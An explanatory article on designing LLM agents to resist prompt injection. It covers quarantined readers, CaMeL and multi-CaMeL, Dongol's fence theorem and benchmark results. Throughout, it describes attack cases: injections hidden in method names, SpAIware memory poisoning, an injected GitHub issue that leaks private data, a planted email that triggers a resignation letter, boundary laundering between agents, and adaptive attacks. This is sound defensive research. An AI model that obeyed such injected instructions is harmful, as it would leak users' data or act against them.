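| Answer | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Whole-number score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
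| One of 52 types of software bug | 52 | 5.7 bits |
| Method name of 30 characters | 63³⁰ | about 179 bits |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a software engineering agent that uses other people's code libraries. Hostile documentation could lead it to install a malicious package or write insecure code. In the safest design they consider, a quarantined LLM converts the documentation into a formal description of the library's functions, with method names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent receives only this description, without any of the documentation's explanations or examples.

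A 30-character name made of upper- and lower-case letters, digits and underscores can hold about 179 bits (30 × log₂ 63), enough for a short instruction in English. In his 2025 post about the patterns, Willison speculated that an attacker could use the 29-character name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which refers to a command that deletes files without confirmation. A coding agent might well ignore it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rightly call it "unlikely" that an injection would survive strict formatting, whereas a yes-or-no answer would make it impossible.

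*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* proposes that a policy could let an untrusted yes-or-no answer affect a consequential action, because the attacker's influence is limited to one bit. But a one-bit answer can still cause harm, for example by approving a payment, so whether this is acceptable depends on the action. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the evaluation of FIDES didn't use this option.

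Small answers can also combine into text, as when a long list of numbers spells out a sentence with one number for each letter. Jacob and colleagues let only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from fixed sets of options reach the privileged agent in their system, and they limit the length of lists to prevent this.

One test of this approach used an agent that fixes bugs. A quarantined agent reads the bug report and returns the type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and the files and line numbers to check. A planner that sees only this information drafts three ways to fix the bug. A judge that has read the report picks one by its number, and the privileged agent then writes the fix.

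On 180 real bug reports, an injected request for an extra file succeeded 98.9% of the time against an ordinary agent and never against the restricted one. But the restrictions reduced the share of bugs fixed from 68.3% to 45.0%, a drop Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of the written explanations in real reports. A meeting scheduler did as well under similar restrictions, completing 91% of its tasks compared with 90% without them, because a list of time slots contained the information it needed. In both cases, an attacker can still send false information, such as wrong line numbers.

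### Choosing a pattern

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several designs for an assistant that searches a user's files and acts on what it finds. The user might ask it to move all tax-related PDFs into one folder, sort the downloads folder into categories, or identify songs and rename them by artist and title. An attacker can control the contents and names of some files.

| Design | What the assistant can do | What an attacker can still achieve |
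|---|---|---|
| Open shell, where the model can run any command | In principle, all of these tasks, though it may delete files by mistake | Run any command |
| Open shell with user confirmation | The same tasks, with constant interruptions | Get a harmful command approved by making it look innocent |
| Action-selector | Only what the developers' fixed commands allow, with little ability to search by meaning | Nothing through the files, because the model never reads them |
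| Plan-then-execute | Tasks whose commands don't depend on earlier results | Misuse the planned commands, for example to move private files to a public drive |
| Isolated readers (map-reduce or dual LLM) | Tasks that divide into a separate question about each file | Get the hostile file itself moved or copied to the wrong place |

The action-selector is the safest of these designs, but it gives up most of what the user wanted from an LLM. Isolated readers can still judge a file by its contents, and a hostile file can affect only how it is treated itself. The model that controls the tools mustn't read the file names either, since an attacker may have written those too. The software can refer to files by number instead. The standard `find` command is also a risk because it can run code on the files it finds, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a replacement that only searches.

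The three requests need different kinds of answer. Finding the tax documents requires only a yes or no for each file, and sorting the downloads requires only a category from a fixed list. The third request needs a song title, which is free text, so the controlling model should handle it only as a variable. Even then, the new file name could carry an injection to the next program that reads the folder.

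Once a designer has listed an agent's untrusted inputs and consequential actions, four questions narrow the choice:

1. Can the agent do its job without a model reading untrusted text? If so, use an action-selector, or a plan in which only code touches the data.
2. Would a yes or no, a number or a category from each document be enough? If so, use map-reduce.
3. Does an action need free text from a document, such as an address? If so, use a dual LLM or a program like CaMeL's, with a policy for every value that could do harm.
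4. Must the agent read free text and then decide what to do next? None of these patterns makes that safe, so a person has to approve the consequential actions, or the agent shouldn't do the task.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns within one agent, because no single pattern is likely to be enough for every threat. The file assistant could fix its program in advance, use isolated readers to judge the files, and have no command that can reach a public drive. If strangers could send it requests, it would also have to limit each person to files they were already allowed to open, because an isolated reader doesn't protect against a hostile request.

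## Checking a design for proof, failure and cost

In the abstract of their 2025 paper on design patterns, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues promise agents with "provable resistance to prompt injection". They argue for each pattern informally and work through ten case studies, but give no theorems or experiments. They kept the patterns simple so that people could analyse them, but left most of that analysis to others. Anyone who wants to call a finished agent provably secure has to find out what has been proved about its design, and under which assumptions.

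### Security relative to an agent that never obeys

A proof that a design is secure needs a definition of security. The classical one is noninterference, which requires that nothing the attacker sees depends on secret data. If two runs of a program receive the same input from the attacker and differ only in their secrets, they must look identical to the attacker.

Few useful agents could meet the standard of noninterference. If Alice's assistant answers emailed meeting requests with the times she is free, anyone who sends a request learns something about her calendar. This violates the standard, even though sharing those times is the assistant's job.

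*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an injection never lets an attacker tell two secrets apart when no input to the reference agent would let them do so.

If an injection makes Alice's assistant send out her calendar, it leaks nothing extra, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same reply. But if the assistant can also access a password reset code and an injection makes it include the code, the real agent is insecure, because no email would get the reference agent to reveal it. Nobody has to list what the assistant may disclose, since the assistant's plan already determines that.

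The basic definition can count an agent as relatively secure even when an injection makes it leak more than it normally would. For example, an agent might tell callers whether they have guessed a PIN correctly. A caller can already distinguish any two PINs by guessing one of them, so the agent would still count as relatively secure if an injection made it read out the whole PIN. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rules this out, and the main theorem holds for that version too.

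### The fence theorem

The theorem covers agents whose tool calls and untrusted reads all pass through a monitor, which is ordinary software that allows or refuses each one. If the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could make the agent call, and does so no later than the first untrusted read, the agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan. Dongol calls this revocation a fence.

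In the proof, the real agent differs from the reference agent only in the extra calls that injections add. The model can't obey an injection before reading it, and once it has read one, the monitor refuses those calls. If the attacker can't see the refusals, every run looks exactly like a run of the reference agent. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the argument, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents.

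The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call. It also assumes that neither a secret nor the monitor's responses affect when the model follows an injection. The attacker may see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their exact timing.

Small changes to when an agent loses or regains its tools can undo the protection. If an agent reads an email before it loses its sending tool, an injection in the email can make it send out whatever it remembers from earlier sessions. Restoring tools while the email is still in the model's context is also risky. An agent that handles one request after another can regain its tools by starting a fresh session, but only if nothing untrusted carries over.

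SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT reported in 2024, exploited this kind of carry-over. A web page or document made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, ChatGPT loaded the instruction and followed it by displaying images whose addresses contained the user's messages. A monitor would have to treat loading such a memory as another read of untrusted data.

Fences also block useful work. In one reported attack, an outsider's issue on a public GitHub repository led an agent to publish private data in a pull request (a proposed code change). A fence that revokes the agent's ability to open pull requests once it reads an issue would prevent this, but it would also keep the agent from submitting a fix for the issue.

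Relative security doesn't measure that loss of usefulness, because the reference agent runs under the same restrictions. A monitor that refuses every call makes any agent relatively secure, so a designer has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

### Proofs about dual LLM agents

In the dual LLM pattern, an injection can't add a tool call, but it can corrupt an answer from the quarantined LLM. Dongol studied a plan in which the system reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, has the quarantined LLM write a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the attacker.

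Without tags that record where values came from, this agent leaks the notes, because the email can make the quarantined LLM quote them in a reply that the plan then sends. With tags like CaMeL's, the reply counts as private because the notes were among its inputs, so the monitor blocks it. The agent is then secure however the quarantined LLM behaves, but the monitor also blocks legitimate replies. The agent still leaks if the attacker can see the contents of blocked messages, for example through an error message.

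Another plan leaks data despite its tags, because it sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined LLM's answer. Both numbers are public constants in the plan, so they pass the tag check. But an injection can make the answer depend on Alice's notes, and the attacker then learns one bit about them. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this channel by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol did not model that mode.

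Each verdict applies to one plan and covers only leaks, not hijacking, in which an injection makes the agent do something harmful without revealing anything. For example, a planted email made OpenAI's browser agent send a resignation letter. That attack would pass the test because the letter revealed nothing about the user's data to the attacker. Dongol's framework also excludes planning mistakes, systems of several agents, and agents that choose each step as they go.

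Some designs can therefore fairly be called "provable" for some kinds of leak and under stated assumptions, but Dongol's theorems do not establish this for the six patterns as a whole.

### What a user's approval protects

User confirmation lets an agent keep using a tool after it has read untrusted text. The protection this gives depends on what the user approves.

Suppose Alice approves a reply to an email, and the software records only that the agent may send one message. If the model follows an injected instruction before the reply goes out, it can use that permission to send her private data to the attacker. The software then blocks Alice's reply because the message to the attacker used up the approval.

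If the software records the exact message that Alice approved, the injection can't send anything else. Dongol proved this version secure against an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages, provided the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever. Timing can still leak a little information. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the injected call sends it one step early, and an attacker who can precisely time the message learns that the two match.

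The proof treats the approved message as trusted, so it relies heavily on Alice's review. If the agent drafted the reply after reading a hostile email, the draft may already contain private data encoded in invisible characters. Requiring the sent message to match the approved draft exactly would then guarantee that the hidden data is sent too.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that Alice may also be tired or overloaded, and that reviewing an email is harder through a voice interface than on a desktop screen. With a coding agent, even an attentive user may miss the attack. A hijacked agent could avoid asking permission to install a malicious package by adding a reference to it in the code. The user might then install the package when the program fails to run.

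### Secure agents that become insecure together

A design can also fail when one agent hands work to another. In the recruitment example by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the injection in the applicant summary got through this way, although every agent ran CaMeL and followed its own plan correctly. They call this boundary laundering because untrusted text becomes trusted as it passes from one agent to the next.

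They also show that the problem is general. In any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted text, some user request will lead an agent to plan from that text if the agents are flexible enough to use one tool's result in a request to another agent. Many requests don't lead to this, so protecting each agent separately still stops some attacks. Running CaMeL in each agent blocked every attempt in five trials of a known attack that had to hijack a single database agent.

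The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents two separate parts. In the recruitment example, the call would look roughly like this:

```
messaging_agent(
    message="Post the attached summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary}
)
```

The messaging agent's privileged LLM reads only the message, and its program fetches the summary later without showing it to that model. The interpreter rejects any call in which the message depends on a tool's output. It also keeps a record of the summary's sources attached to the summary for later policy checks.

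Multi-CaMeL restores control-flow integrity to the whole hierarchy, but untrusted data can still determine which of the planned branches runs. In the current software, a flaw inherited from CaMeL's interpreter can also leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition influenced it. The design doesn't yet cover agents that share a memory or talk to each other as equals.

### What the protection costs

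Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attack success on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among specialised agents. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each combination of model and set-up. They measured the loss of performance on ordinary work using 112 attack-free tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. All figures in the table are percentages.

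| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent | Attack success, multi-CaMeL | Task success, no CaMeL | Task success, CaMeL in each agent | Task success, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 |
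| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 79.5 | 57.9 | 54.7 |

Running CaMeL in each agent stopped nearly all the attacks, and all the rest succeeded through boundary laundering. It also reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that more capable models tend to lose less, but the evidence is mixed. With CaMeL in each agent, GPT-5.5 lost only 5.4 points, but Fable 5 lost 21.4, more than GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trend is clearer with multi-CaMeL, where the two strongest models lost less than the other three.

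How much a design reduces task success also depends on the tasks. On MultiAgentDojo without attacks, multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's task success from 86.6% to 66.0%, and GPT-4.1's from 78.4% to 24.7%. Most failures occurred because the agent committed to a plan before it had seen the data. Sometimes one agent couldn't find the requested equipment or dates and returned data for something similar, which the requesting agent used without noticing the substitution.

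A system may complete a task but do it badly. In one task, the system must visit two people's websites and send them feedback. In a multi-CaMeL run that Peters-Gill and colleagues describe as successful, the system wrote the feedback, including praise for one site's clean design, into its plan before it had read either site.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of task success are unfair to system-level defences. In earlier tests on AgentDojo, such defences reduced task completion by up to 30%, but the protected agents had to finish without any human approval, while the unprotected ones could take risky actions freely. Real products often ask for approval first, as GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code does before any tool call that does more than read.

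They therefore also propose measuring the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes, and the share of tasks it can complete with at most *k* approvals each. On AgentDojo, basic tracking of where data came from cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Their agent Prudentia, which considers the security policies when it plans, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. Both measures assume that the user approves every necessary action, so they capture how often an agent interrupts the user but not how well the user spots attacks.

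### Attacks that adapt to the design

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on MultiAgentDojo without CaMeL, so on that test adding CaMeL made the model less useful without preventing any successful attacks. But the attacks were static, and recent models had already become good at resisting static attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show general resistance, since adaptive attacks have beaten every leading model tested on a large scale.

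So far, few studies have tested system-level defences against adaptive attackers. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to rewrite injections based only on whether earlier versions had worked. Five of the ten defences tested kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero on an agent using GPT-4o-mini. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against four of those five. Against PIGuard, a filter trained to detect injections, the rate rose from 0% to 28.0%.

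The exception was Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls with rules about tools and their arguments. It isn't one of the six patterns, but it also limits what a model can do after an injection succeeds. Attacks worked best when users let the text the agent read determine its actions, which the patterns mostly rule out.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar preliminary result for one system-level defence. Static attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6%. The paper leaves the same test of CaMeL to future work.

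### Twin Agent

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) designed and attacked a looser version of the dual LLM pattern. The Safe Agent has the tools but never sees the untrusted text. The Explore Agent reads that text, follows what the Safe Agent has done so far, and can send it a short hint before each step.

For bug fixing, a hint can contain at most 100 characters, and a detector checks each hint for injections. The design relies on the observation that successful attacks on the latest models tend to be long, while a useful hint about the next step can be short.

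On 232 bug reports with static injections, an unprotected agent using GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97.0% of the attacks. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs and carried out none of the attacks. A dual agent that allowed no communication between its agents fixed no bugs, because the agent changing the code never learned what the bug was. Jacob and colleagues' restricted agent, which fixed 45.0% of the bugs in another set of reports, is a more informative comparison.

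On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks and CaMeL completed 30.9%. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Twin Agent and never against CaMeL. Hu and colleagues cut CaMeL's retries from ten to three to save computing time, and they attribute part of its low completion rate to that change. The rate reported in CaMeL's original evaluation was about 35%.

The adaptive attack began with an automated search for short hints that might persuade the Safe Agent to add or delete a file. Hu and colleagues then planted instructions in the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy those hints, which it always did when tested separately. In full runs, malicious hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of the 232 (4.7%).

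When Hu and colleagues reran those 11 cases five times each, no attack succeeded, so they attributed the earlier successes to chance. An attacker who can file many reports could still get through by chance. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% probability of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 62% of the time.

Hu and colleagues state that Twin Agent offers no formal guarantee. It also costs about twice as much per bug as the unprotected agent. It is better suited to work that somebody can inspect and undo than to actions such as payments.

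### A checklist for a finished design

1. Write down what an attacker can see, including error messages and the timing of replies. Check that any claimed proof covers all of it.
2. Confirm that the agent loses every dangerous tool before it first reads untrusted text. Check whether that text could make it read from a server the attacker runs, since the choice of page can itself reveal a secret.
3. Restore tools only in a fresh session, and treat saved memory as untrusted.
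4. If the plan branches on an untrusted answer, work out what an attacker could learn or cause through each branch.
5. Make each approval apply to one exact action, and show the user its full contents, including invisible characters.
6. Wherever one agent instructs another, check that software keeps tool results out of the instruction.
7. Run ordinary tasks with and without the protection. Read the results as well as the scores, and count the approvals.
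8. Have someone who knows the design attack it repeatedly and revise the attacks after each failure.
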